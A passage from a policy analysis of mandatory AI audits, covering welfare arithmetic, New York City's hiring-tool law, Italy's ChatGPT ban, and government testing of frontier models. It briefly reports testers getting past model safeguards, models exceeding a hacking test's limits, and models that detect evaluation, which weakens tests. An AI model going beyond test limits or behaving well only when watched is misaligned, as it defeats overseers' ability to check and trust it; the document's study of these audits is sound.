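At a captured share of 0.25, the mandate stops 32% of deployments and raises average welfare from 30 to 32.64. Suppose instead that all of those firms continue with unaudited systems that are just as useful but cause harm of 30 each instead of 20. The harm might be greater because the substitutes were built for another purpose, or because nobody in the firm monitors them. These deployments are worth 16 on average, so each one lowers welfare by 14. Average welfare becomes

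32.64 + 0.32 × (16 − 30) = 28.16,

which is below the 30 without a mandate. The mandate's gain of 2.64 disappears once about 59% of the deterred deployments switch. The table shows average welfare under other assumptions about the substitutes.

| Harm from each substitute | None switch | Half switch | All switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32.64 | 33.60 | 34.56 |
| 20 | 32.64 | 32.00 | 31.36 |
| 30 | 32.64 | 30.40 | 28.16 |

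Even if everyone switches to substitutes, the mandate raises welfare as long as the substitutes are no more harmful than the original systems. The gain disappears only if each substitute causes harm of more than about 24.

A mandate that deters too much use can still raise welfare if deployments switch to unaudited substitutes. At a captured share of 0.16, half of the deployments stop, and average welfare falls to 28.5. The lost deployments were worth 25 on average before subtracting harm. If they all continue on substitutes with harm of 20, average welfare rises to 31, which is higher than without a mandate. If the harm is 30, it falls to 26.

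These figures hold only if firms that can justify the audit don't switch. But such a firm would save 8 by switching. If every firm in the example switched to a substitute with harm of 30, average welfare would be 50 − 30 = 20. Firms will stay with the audited system only if the substitute is less useful to them or they expect to pay a penalty for using it.

### What happened in New York City

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, leaves employers to decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Employers must publish a yearly bias audit of any covered tool and notify candidates. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgement. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different obligations. For example, an employer that gives the software's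 score and an interview equal weight does not have to comply.

In late 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to 30 minutes on each and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. A separate count cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) found only 19 published audits linked to the law in its first six months.

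The 95% of employers that posted nothing may not all have been breaking the law. Some may not have used a covered tool. Others may have decided that their tool was exempt, not known about the law, still been looking for an auditor, or put the report somewhere the students didn't look. Some may have commissioned an audit and kept the result to themselves. Wright and colleagues call the lack of a posting "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell whether it is legal.

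The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied an audit report. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. That is a clear case of deterred deployment, but 26 replies are too few to show how common such cases are. The sample also consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

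Employers have a reason to hide unfavourable audits. Under a federal rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, so publishing such a ratio could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency build a case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The published results therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

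The law's penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost as much as $547,500. If an audit costs $8,000, as in the running example, a 1.5% chance of paying that maximum would make the audit cheaper than the expected penalty. But a bad audit result might also bring lawsuits, and employers had little reason to fear a penalty during the law's first two years.

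The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. City officials had reviewed published material from 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

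The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its early priorities. These changes may increase the number of audits, but they may also persuade more employers to stop using the tools in New York.

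Employers that escape the mandate by redefining their software keep using the same system, so in the running example the harm stays at 20. If every firm did this, welfare would return to 30, minus what the firms spent on legal advice. Redefinition therefore loses most of the mandate's potential benefit but does little new damage. It may even help if the employer actually starts to weigh other evidence, since a fault in the software would then determine the outcome of fewer applications.

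### Going back to human decisions

The employer that stopped using hiring tools for its New York jobs presumably had people do more of the screening. Whether applicants were better off depends on how fairly those people chose. Wright and colleagues point out that no law requires employers to disclose bias among human reviewers, so an applicant who avoids an audited tool has no way to compare its bias with the reviewers' bias.

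Human reviewers can discriminate. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. That is an impact ratio of 0.67, lower than at least 377 of the 386 ratios in the New York audits. A much larger experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, published in 2022, found a smaller gap of about 2 percentage points at big American companies, where roughly a quarter of applicants heard back. That implies a ratio of about 0.92, which is higher than many software vendors could guarantee.

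The running example counts no harm from the human decisions that replace a deterred system. If each replacement causes harm of *h*, average welfare at a captured share of 0.25 is 32.64 − 0.32*h*, and the mandate's gain disappears when *h* reaches 8.25. The mandate can therefore lower welfare even when people are less than half as harmful as the unaudited software, which causes harm of 20, because society also loses the software's benefits.

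Wright and colleagues suggest that the most effective disclosure rule would cover both the software and its alternative. An audit law could require employers that screen some applications by hand to publish selection rates for those too, using the same formula. This would raise compliance costs, but human judgement would no longer count as harmless under the law simply because nobody has measured it.

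### How Italians got round a ban

Stronger evidence about circumvention comes from Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used the ban to study more than 36,000 software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared Italians with developers in Austria, France and Spain over four workdays before the ban began and four after.

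Italy's ChatGPT ban had no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to do any productive work on GitHub in the first two workdays after it began, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Italian developers as a whole resolved fewer reported problems. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes may have slowed beginners down, though they can't rule out that it simply distracted them. Chatbots have improved so much since then that these results are a poor guide to how a ban would affect output today.

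The first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported that output fell by about 50% for two workdays. That figure referred to one measure, the chance that a developer with an organisational affiliation published a new software release, and only 2.4% of those developers did so on a given day. The 2024 paper replaces that version. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the same ban, found that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7%, so researchers still disagree about whether the ban reduced output.

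The two research teams agree that Italians looked for ways round the block. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched for VPNs without the ban. On Google's index, which runs from 0 to 100, searches were 52 points above that estimate on the first workday and 21 points above on average over the week. Tor, a network that hides users' locations, has standard entry points and unlisted ones, called bridges, that are harder to block. The number of Italians using bridges rose by about 9%, while use of the standard entry points barely changed.

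The study's figures show that some people react within days, but not what share of ChatGPT's Italian users regained access. A person may search for a VPN several times without installing one, and someone who already has one doesn't need to search. The study therefore can't show whether switching would pass the 59% at which the running example's gain disappears.

The Italian ban also differs from an audit rule because it took away a product people were already using, with almost no warning, whereas companies usually have years to prepare for an audit law. An audited product also stays on the market, perhaps at a higher price. One person could get round the Italian ban in a few minutes with a VPN or Tor, but a hospital could hardly run its diagnostic software that way, and many companies prohibit both tools on their networks.

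On the other hand, the ban ended within a month, while an audit mandate gives businesses time to find a foreign supplier or build their own system. Italian developers could also replace ChatGPT legally, because GitHub's coding assistant and chatbots such as Claude and Bard remained available, according to Kreitmeir and Raschky. Their study did not track how many developers did so.

Foreign and downloadable models are probably a bigger problem for some mandates than for others. The EU's rules apply to providers outside Europe, so buying a high-risk system from abroad does not legally avoid the checks, though the rules may be hard to enforce against a distant seller. A company that downloads an open-weight model and turns it into a hiring tool may itself become the provider, but regulators will have trouble finding a tool that never goes on sale. The Illinois law gives users much less reason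 to switch, since its audits should barely affect the price or release dates of frontier models. The law does not require audits of smaller developers' models, which some users will prefer anyway.

### Unapproved AI at work

Employees don't need a VPN to use a chatbot their employer hasn't approved. A 2025 MIT study found that only 40% of companies had bought subscriptions to AI language models, while staff at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools for work (Fortune, 2025). The researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects.

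The 90% is a share of companies, so a company with thousands of staff could count even if only a few of them used their own tools. The sample was small and relied heavily on managers, who may not know what their staff do.

Survey estimates of unsanctioned AI use at work vary widely. In late 2025 and early 2026, Lenovo surveyed 6,000 people at organisations with at least 1,000 workers. Between a fifth and a third used AI outside their IT department's control, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. Lenovo sells technology to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in their worrying about control. In an online survey of 1,020 employees in May 2026, 76% had used AI tools they found themselves, according to HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*. The gap may come partly from the questions, since an employee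 who finds her own tool may still use it with the IT department's knowledge.

Audit laws didn't cause this, since most of these employees work in places with no AI audit mandate. Many have been given nothing better. In the May 2026 survey, 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* describes another survey, in which only 33% of employees considered their approved tools fully adequate. Among those who used unapproved tools, 57% said their direct managers knew.

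Still, the surveys suggest that employees often have a substitute available. If a mandate leads a company to cancel its official screening tool, a recruiter with 200 applications can paste them into a chatbot and ask for the best ten. Her ranking might fall under New York City's law just as the cancelled software did, but the company may have no record of it, and an auditor would have no selection rates to check. About three-quarters of the unapproved users in the accountancy journal's survey admitted sharing possibly sensitive information, which adds a privacy risk that the official tool might have avoided.

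This kind of switching is most likely where a general chatbot can do the job, such as summarising CVs or marking essays, and much less likely where AI is part of a machine or a company's core systems. A radiologist can't easily replace an approved cancer detector with a personal chatbot account, and a bank that makes thousands of loan decisions a day needs software connected to its own records. A single estimate of unapproved use across all workplaces would therefore be a bad guide to how much switching a particular mandate would cause.

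### Which remedies would deter more deployments?

Wright and colleagues propose broadening the law's scope by defining a hiring tool by its purpose. The law would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Employers could no longer avoid an audit by redefining their process, and everyone would know which tools needed one. A public register of audit reports would make missing ones easier to notice.

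But a broader definition also covers more harmless systems. It would include a spreadsheet that ranks ten applicants by years of experience, because the spreadsheet turns data into a ranking, and its owner is unlikely to pay for an audit. A threshold based on the number of people affected would exempt it. In the running example, closing off substitutes with harm of 30 raises average welfare from 28.16 to 32.64 at a captured share of 0.25. At a share of 0.16, closing off substitutes with harm of 20 lowers average welfare from 31 to 28.5. Legislators should therefore find out what people are switching to before trying to prevent the switch.

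A government can adopt a procurement rule against buying unaudited AI for its own use. Vendors that don't want public contracts can ignore the rule, so it deters fewer deployments than a general mandate. Revenue from a large contract could also pay for an audit that reassures private customers. The rule would still keep some small vendors out of the public market, and it wouldn't stop civil servants from using personal chatbot accounts for work unless the agency also controlled how staff used AI.

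**Duties on deployers.** An employer knows more than a software vendor about what its recruiters do, so the law could require it to keep a list of the AI tools used in hiring decisions, forbid personal accounts for that work and give staff an approved tool. These duties address unapproved use directly, and the surveys suggest that supplying a good tool would help more than banning bad ones. But every deployer would bear the cost of keeping records, including the thirty-employee cleaning company, and some would go back to human decisions to avoid it.

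New York City puts all the legal duties on the employer. Most employers rent their software, though, and Wright and colleagues note that neither employers nor their auditors usually have access to the vendor's training data or the system's inner workings. A law could instead make the vendor responsible for auditing the system and the employer responsible only for how its own staff use it. The employer would then also have less to gain from describing its process in a way that avoids the audit requirement.

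Mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's audits, would reduce deterrence. Suppose a system in the running example needs a second audit costing 8 to be used in another country, and this audit finds nothing new. At a captured share of 0.25, the second audit raises the deployment threshold from 32 to 64 and lowers average welfare from 32.64 to about 20.2. Accepting the first audit would avoid that loss. Fewer vendors would withdraw from small markets, so fewer customers there would need to look for an unaudited alternative.

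If countries recognize each other's audits, vendors may have their systems audited wherever auditors are most lenient. Countries could recognize only audits that meet a shared minimum standard, but hiring laws differ, and an audit of selection rates by American racial categories may provide little useful information in Italy. Recognition is easier for the parts of an audit that don't depend on local law, such as security tests or a review of technical documentation.

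Employers in New York City that publish a bad audit result may help someone sue them, while those that publish nothing have faced little risk. A safe harbour could give employers a limited time to fix a fault before anyone could use the audit against them. This would make publishing safer and remove one reason to abandon a useful tool. It would also weaken the position of applicants the software had already rejected, so the protection should probably cover only the period after the audit and end if the employer doesn't fix the fault.

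## How much harm do audits prevent?

An audit prevents harm only if somebody acts differently because of it. A developer may fix a fault before release or in a system that people already use. A company that expects an audit may take more care beforehand. An auditor's report can also give a regulator or a court the evidence to stop a harmful practice.

The running example assumes that audits and the repairs they prompt remove half of the harm. At a captured share of 0.25, the mandate would break even if they removed about 31%. That is less than the 40% at which an audit's benefit covers its cost of 8, because the fee also keeps some harmful systems out of use. Nobody has measured how much harm AI audits and the resulting repairs remove. Most researchers have instead counted the faults that auditors find.

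### From a fault to a harm

The harm an audit avoids depends on what would have happened without it:

harm avoided = harm per month × share the repair removes × months until someone else would have fixed the fault.

Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 30 good applicants a month, and after an audit the vendor makes a repair that prevents 20 of those rejections each month. The audit has prevented 120 wrongful rejections if complaints would have exposed the fault six months later, but almost none if the vendor was about to replace the tool anyway. An audit also prevents almost none if nobody acts on the finding, as New York City's law allows.

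### Face analysis before and after an audit

The best-known before-and-after evidence on AI audits is several years old. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. They warned the companies privately and named them in public in February 2018. That August, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same photographs and added Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in 2019. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates among the groups tested.

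| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies named in the audit had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Overall accuracy also rose, so the new versions were more useful as well as fairer. But there are no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, so nobody can tell how much they improved over the same period.

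Amazon's later record strengthens the case that the audits caused the repairs. Amazon updated its software after being named in the 2019 results. On a new set of photographs, *Saving Face* (2020) measured a gap of 0.5 points for Amazon and 0.25 for Microsoft, compared with 19.1 for another company, Clarifai. Because the photographs were different, the fall from 31.4 to 0.5 is not an exact measure of Amazon's progress.

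The same study found large gaps on other tasks and suggested that companies may fix only what auditors publicly test. A company's own account of a fix can also mislead. IBM reported a 3.5% error rate for darker-skinned women on a copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

Improvements in accuracy do not show how much harm the audits prevented. Misclassifying someone's gender may do little damage in an advertising display, but matching a face to the wrong name could lead to a wrongful arrest. Better accuracy could even increase harm if it encouraged more surveillance. In 2020, after protests against police violence, IBM left the face-recognition market and Amazon paused sales to the police. Those decisions may have affected people more than the accuracy improvements did, though the audits were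 only one of the pressures behind them.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists lawsuits, congressional hearings, voluntary moratoriums and redesigned systems that followed investigations by journalists, academics and campaigners. The list covers only successes, so it doesn't show how often an investigation changes anything. Most of these investigations also weren't mandatory audits. The face-analysis companies, for example, paid no fee and did not have to delay a product.

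### Government testers and frontier models

More recent evidence comes from two government bodies that test frontier models by agreement with the developers, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the British institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed its products, how it enforces its rules and how it trains its monitoring software. Testing continued through both launches, so some of these changes may have come after release.

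Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar tests of the filters that protect its Claude models, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. The testers found weaknesses before and after deployment. One weakness led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single flaw. These accounts come from the companies, which choose what to disclose. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* links to the companies' posts but adds few details.

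The tests very probably made the safeguards stronger, but the harm they prevented could range from none to a great deal. Testers had private information about how the safeguards worked, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious users, so the testers could find weaknesses that a real attacker would have struggled to find. By the end, the British testers set off so many warnings while developing an attack that OpenAI would probably have banned anyone else who tried it. The benefit also depends on how many people would have sought a model's help with a biological weapon, and whether they could have built one.

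CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, shows that checks after release can be useful too. CAISI's testers found two flaws in the released product that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. They first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but later combined them with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A team with a fixed deadline might have stopped after concluding that the flaws were useless.

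Sometimes nobody outside the company confirms that a fix worked. In 2026 the British institute took six hours to develop a method that got past all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking requests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

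In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide for almost three weeks. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

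Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that the technique gave access only to routine defensive security work. If so, users lost a useful model for weeks and got back a slightly less useful one, to prevent very little harm. The government evidently took the risk more seriously, and outsiders have little evidence to judge who was right. This was an emergency order, which an audit before release might have made unnecessary if the auditor had found the same weakness.

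Testing can also create risks. In August 2026, OpenAI learned that models had gone beyond the limits of a British hacking test in 19 cases, two of which involved its GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of these tests already happen without a mandate. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, and five leading American developers had agreed to evaluations before release (SecureWorld, *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, 2026). But a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that the British institute would not get access to some new models. By December, the institute had nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra (Kovacs, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, 2026).

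The Illinois law would not guarantee this access, because auditors check a developer's procedures and don't have to attack its models. The tests by CAISI and the British institute are therefore better evidence for mandatory model testing than for the audit Illinois requires.

### What workplace inspections achieved

Workplace safety offers stronger evidence because regulators have chosen some inspections at random and researchers could count the injuries that followed. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not visited. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% relative to the comparison group. The study found no sign that inspections harmed employment, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival.

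The estimates are imprecise. The abstract appears to give its 95% confidence intervals in logarithms, which convert to a fall of roughly 2% to 16% in injuries and 8% to 40% in costs. The comparison was also weaker than the word "randomized" suggests. The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review with the same title as the study, notes that the researchers did not know which firms had been entered in the random draw but not selected, so they had to pick matching firms themselves. The department rates the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as moderate.

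A later study by the same team avoided this problem. Between 2001 and 2010, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to choose which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 of them. Among the workplaces that inspectors visited, serious injuries fell by 4% over about four years, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Again, the researchers found no significant effect on the businesses.

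That estimate is probably too low, because OSHA later inspected 24% of the workplaces that were not selected in the draw. In the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would help most.

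OSHA spent about $3,400 on each inspection, or between $1,400 and $4,250 for each serious injury prevented. That is very likely good value, even though these figures leave out what employers spent on repairs. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. The California study was the main new evidence at the time, and the smaller effects in the federal lottery are a reason to treat that estimate with caution.

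A fall of 4% to 9% is far below the 50% in the running example. If AI audits removed only 9% of harm, the mandate would lower average welfare by 2.9 at a captured share of 0.25 instead of raising it. But the inspected workplaces were already subject to safety rules, and many had been inspected before, so the studies measure the benefit of one more visit. The first careful check of an AI system could find many more problems.

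Comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces also misses most of the deterrent effect, since employers that weren't randomly selected for inspection had still been careful in case they were. Publicity can greatly increase this effect. In 2020 the economist Matthew Johnson found that a single OSHA press release about one employer's violations improved compliance as much as 210 more inspections would have. Illinois developers must publish a summary of their audit, which may make other companies more careful. New York City has lost much of this benefit because so many audit results remain private.

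The absence of job losses is encouraging for supporters of audits, but government inspections differ from most AI audits in that the employer pays no fee and the workplace stays open while it waits for the inspector. The results therefore suggest that checks can prevent harm without deterring useful activity if the government pays for them and work can continue until they happen. They are weak evidence of how audits affect a vendor that must spend $200,000 before its first sale.

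### Who checks other dangerous industries?

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine audit regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies* to work out who should audit advanced AI. The regimes cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, securities, online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. For each, the researchers asked who designs the audit, who gathers the evidence and who judges it.

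Governments do more of this work when an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risk is uncertain, or the check is expensive or involves sensitive information. In aviation, public bodies take part in all three steps. For radio devices, which are numerous and less dangerous, private auditors gather and judge the evidence while the government supervises the auditors. Governments are also more involved in industries with a few large firms, which need fewer audits.

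Stein and colleagues conclude that governments should help carry out AI tests that need access to a model's inner workings or could reveal how to misuse it. Private auditors could check a developer's procedures and security under public supervision. A large country's government might need hundreds of employees for its share of the work. By this reasoning, Illinois has given private auditors a suitable task but left the most sensitive tests to voluntary agreements.

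Stein and colleagues described how governments usually divide the work, but did not measure how much harm any of the regimes prevented. They acknowledge that politics and history also shaped these arrangements. Their advice is plausible, but the nine cases can't show that AI audits would prevent more harm if governments followed it.

### When a tiny reduction in risk is enough

Counting injuries works because injuries are common. An audit meant to prevent a catastrophe may never have a visible success, so the case for it has to rest on probabilities. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose audits of one developer cost $10 million a year, and a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage. The audits pay for themselves if they reduce the yearly probability of the catastrophe by

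$10 million ÷ $100 billion = 1 in 10,000.

If the developer also has to hold back a new model, and people lose $1 billion of benefits while they wait, the required reduction is

($10 million + $1 billion) ÷ $100 billion ≈ 1 in 100.

The table shows how this threshold changes with the size of the catastrophe and the cost of the delay. The first row uses the minimum property damage that counts as a catastrophe under the Illinois law.

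| Damage from the catastrophe | Fee only | Fee and $100 million lost to delay | Fee and $1 billion lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 9 | Cannot break even |
| $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 91 | 1 in 10 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 100 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

These are reductions in the probability itself, so the original risk has to be larger. An audit that removes half of the risk can reduce it by 1 in 10,000 only if the original risk was at least 1 in 5,000. If audits remove only 9%, as in the workplace study, the original risk must be about 1 in 900. With the $1 billion delay, the original risk must be 1 in 50 every year if audits remove half of it, and 1 in 9 if they remove 9%.

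The loss from delaying a model grows with the number of people who would have used it, while the auditor's fee barely changes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to American consumers. If a new model would add 5% to that, a six-week delay would cost them about $1 billion, or 100 times the fee. The loss is smaller if the old model is nearly as good, and larger once businesses and other countries are included.

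Illinois avoids this drawback by not delaying releases, but an auditor there may find a dangerous weakness months after a release, when it could already have caused a catastrophe. A delay is easier to justify when it is short or when testers have already found a specific danger.

### Why estimates of the risk differ so widely

Stein and colleagues write that the potential harm of advanced AI to outsiders is debated, with some scenarios leading to catastrophe and others to fairly little harm. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert on AI risk put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%. The median forecaster with an excellent record on other questions put it at about 2%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely converged.

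Forecasters have no record of similar disasters from which to estimate the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity. They can reason from other technologies, most of which never came close to killing that many people, or they can treat AI as something new that might eventually outperform people at almost everything. They also disagree about the steps between a dangerous capability and a disaster. A model may give expert advice on making a pathogen, but an attacker would still need materials, skill and luck. Someone who expects several of these obstacles to stop attackers will estimate a much lower probability than someone who thinks AI will help attackers overcome all of them.

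The gap between the 2% and 12% forecasts may matter less than it seems. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. Even at $1 million per life, far less than American regulators normally use, the loss would be $800 trillion. Spread over the years to 2100, the lower forecast is roughly a 1 in 3,600 chance per year. If ten developers each paid the $10 million fee and lost the $1 billion to delay, the audits would be worthwhile if they removed about 5% of that risk. At the higher forecast, removing less than 1% would be enough.

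The dispute is then about whether audits would reduce the risk at all. Supporters can point to the weaknesses that government testers have found and the repairs that followed. Critics can reply that checking a developer's paperwork won't stop a model from escaping control, and that a delay might give the lead to a less careful developer abroad, increasing the danger. Even a small, made-up probability of a very large loss can seem to justify almost any rule.

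The same reasoning applies to the benefits of AI. If a more capable model would help researchers find a drug that saves 10,000 lives a month, valued at $1 million each, then a month's delay loses $10 billion. Critics who expect such breakthroughs therefore think waiting would do great harm, even if they accept that the risk of disaster is substantial. Supporters are more likely to think that most of the benefits will still be there a few months later, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slower adoption starts from the same premise.

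These differences matter most for rules that delay a release. A yearly audit that causes no delay needs to prevent much less harm to be worthwhile. People who disagree by a factor of six about the chance of catastrophe could still agree that such an audit is worth $10 million, provided they believe the auditors would find a problem and the developer would fix it.

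## What happens when the audits are poor?

A poor audit can cost a firm as much as a good one, and so deter as many useful deployments, while preventing much less harm. In the running example, at a captured share of 0.25, the mandate raises average welfare from 30 to 32.64 if audits and the repairs they prompt remove half of the harm. If they remove only 10%, each continuing deployment still causes harm of 18, and average welfare is

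0.68 × (66 − 8 − 18) = 27.2.

Firms pay the same fee and stop the same deployments as before, but the mandate now lowers welfare by 2.8. The break-even level rises from about 31% to 65% when the captured share is 0.16, because audits then have to make up for many more lost deployments.

Auditors can also reject sound systems. Suppose audits remove half of the harm, but auditors wrongly reject some systems at random. Society loses 56 on average from each mistake, so the gain of 2.64 disappears if auditors wrongly reject about 7% of the systems they examine. This danger exists only where a bad audit result blocks a sale, as it can under the EU's rules but not under the Illinois or New York City laws.

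### Why auditors miss faults

In most audit markets, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports serious faults may lose the next contract. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the auditor may still believe that future work, or future access to the company's models, depends on a favourable report. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small organisations, which can easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

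The company also controls what the auditor sees. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from the British government's technology department (DSIT), lists access to information among the main problems in the country's audit market, alongside quality and skills. Even an accurate finding can mislead if the auditor saw only some of the company's systems. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit that correctly finds a company's main product safe while a riskier internal model goes unexamined. A company might also relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool the week after the audit. Or it might protect its public product well but leave the model itself easy to steal.

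A company that knows how its product will be tested can raise the score without improving the product. The hiring tool described earlier passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.75. If the vendor passes two more women chosen at random, the ratio rises to 0.80, which meets the usual American rule of thumb, but the tool is no better at recognising good applicants. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that models increasingly suspect they are being evaluated. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

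### What happened when Gujarat changed its auditors' incentives

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must hire a private firm to do a yearly environmental audit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for two years. Factories in the control group chose and paid their own auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

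Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings lay just below the limit. The reforms made auditors 80% less likely to report wrongly that a plant met a standard. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully for the plants in the reformed group. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, so the old incentives explain much of the false reporting.

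Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations, but this effect was modest next to the change in the reports. An honest report reduces pollution only if somebody acts on it, and the regulator mostly punished extreme violations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much random assignment or repeat measurements would have achieved alone. The lesson also applies better to some AI audits than to others. A measurement of dust from a chimney has a correct value, and a second engineer can check it soon afterwards. A second auditor could recalculate a hiring tool's selection rates just as easily. But two honest experts might disagree about whether a frontier developer's safety procedures are adequate, and a repeat audit would not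 settle who was right.

### Vendors that meet only the visible standard

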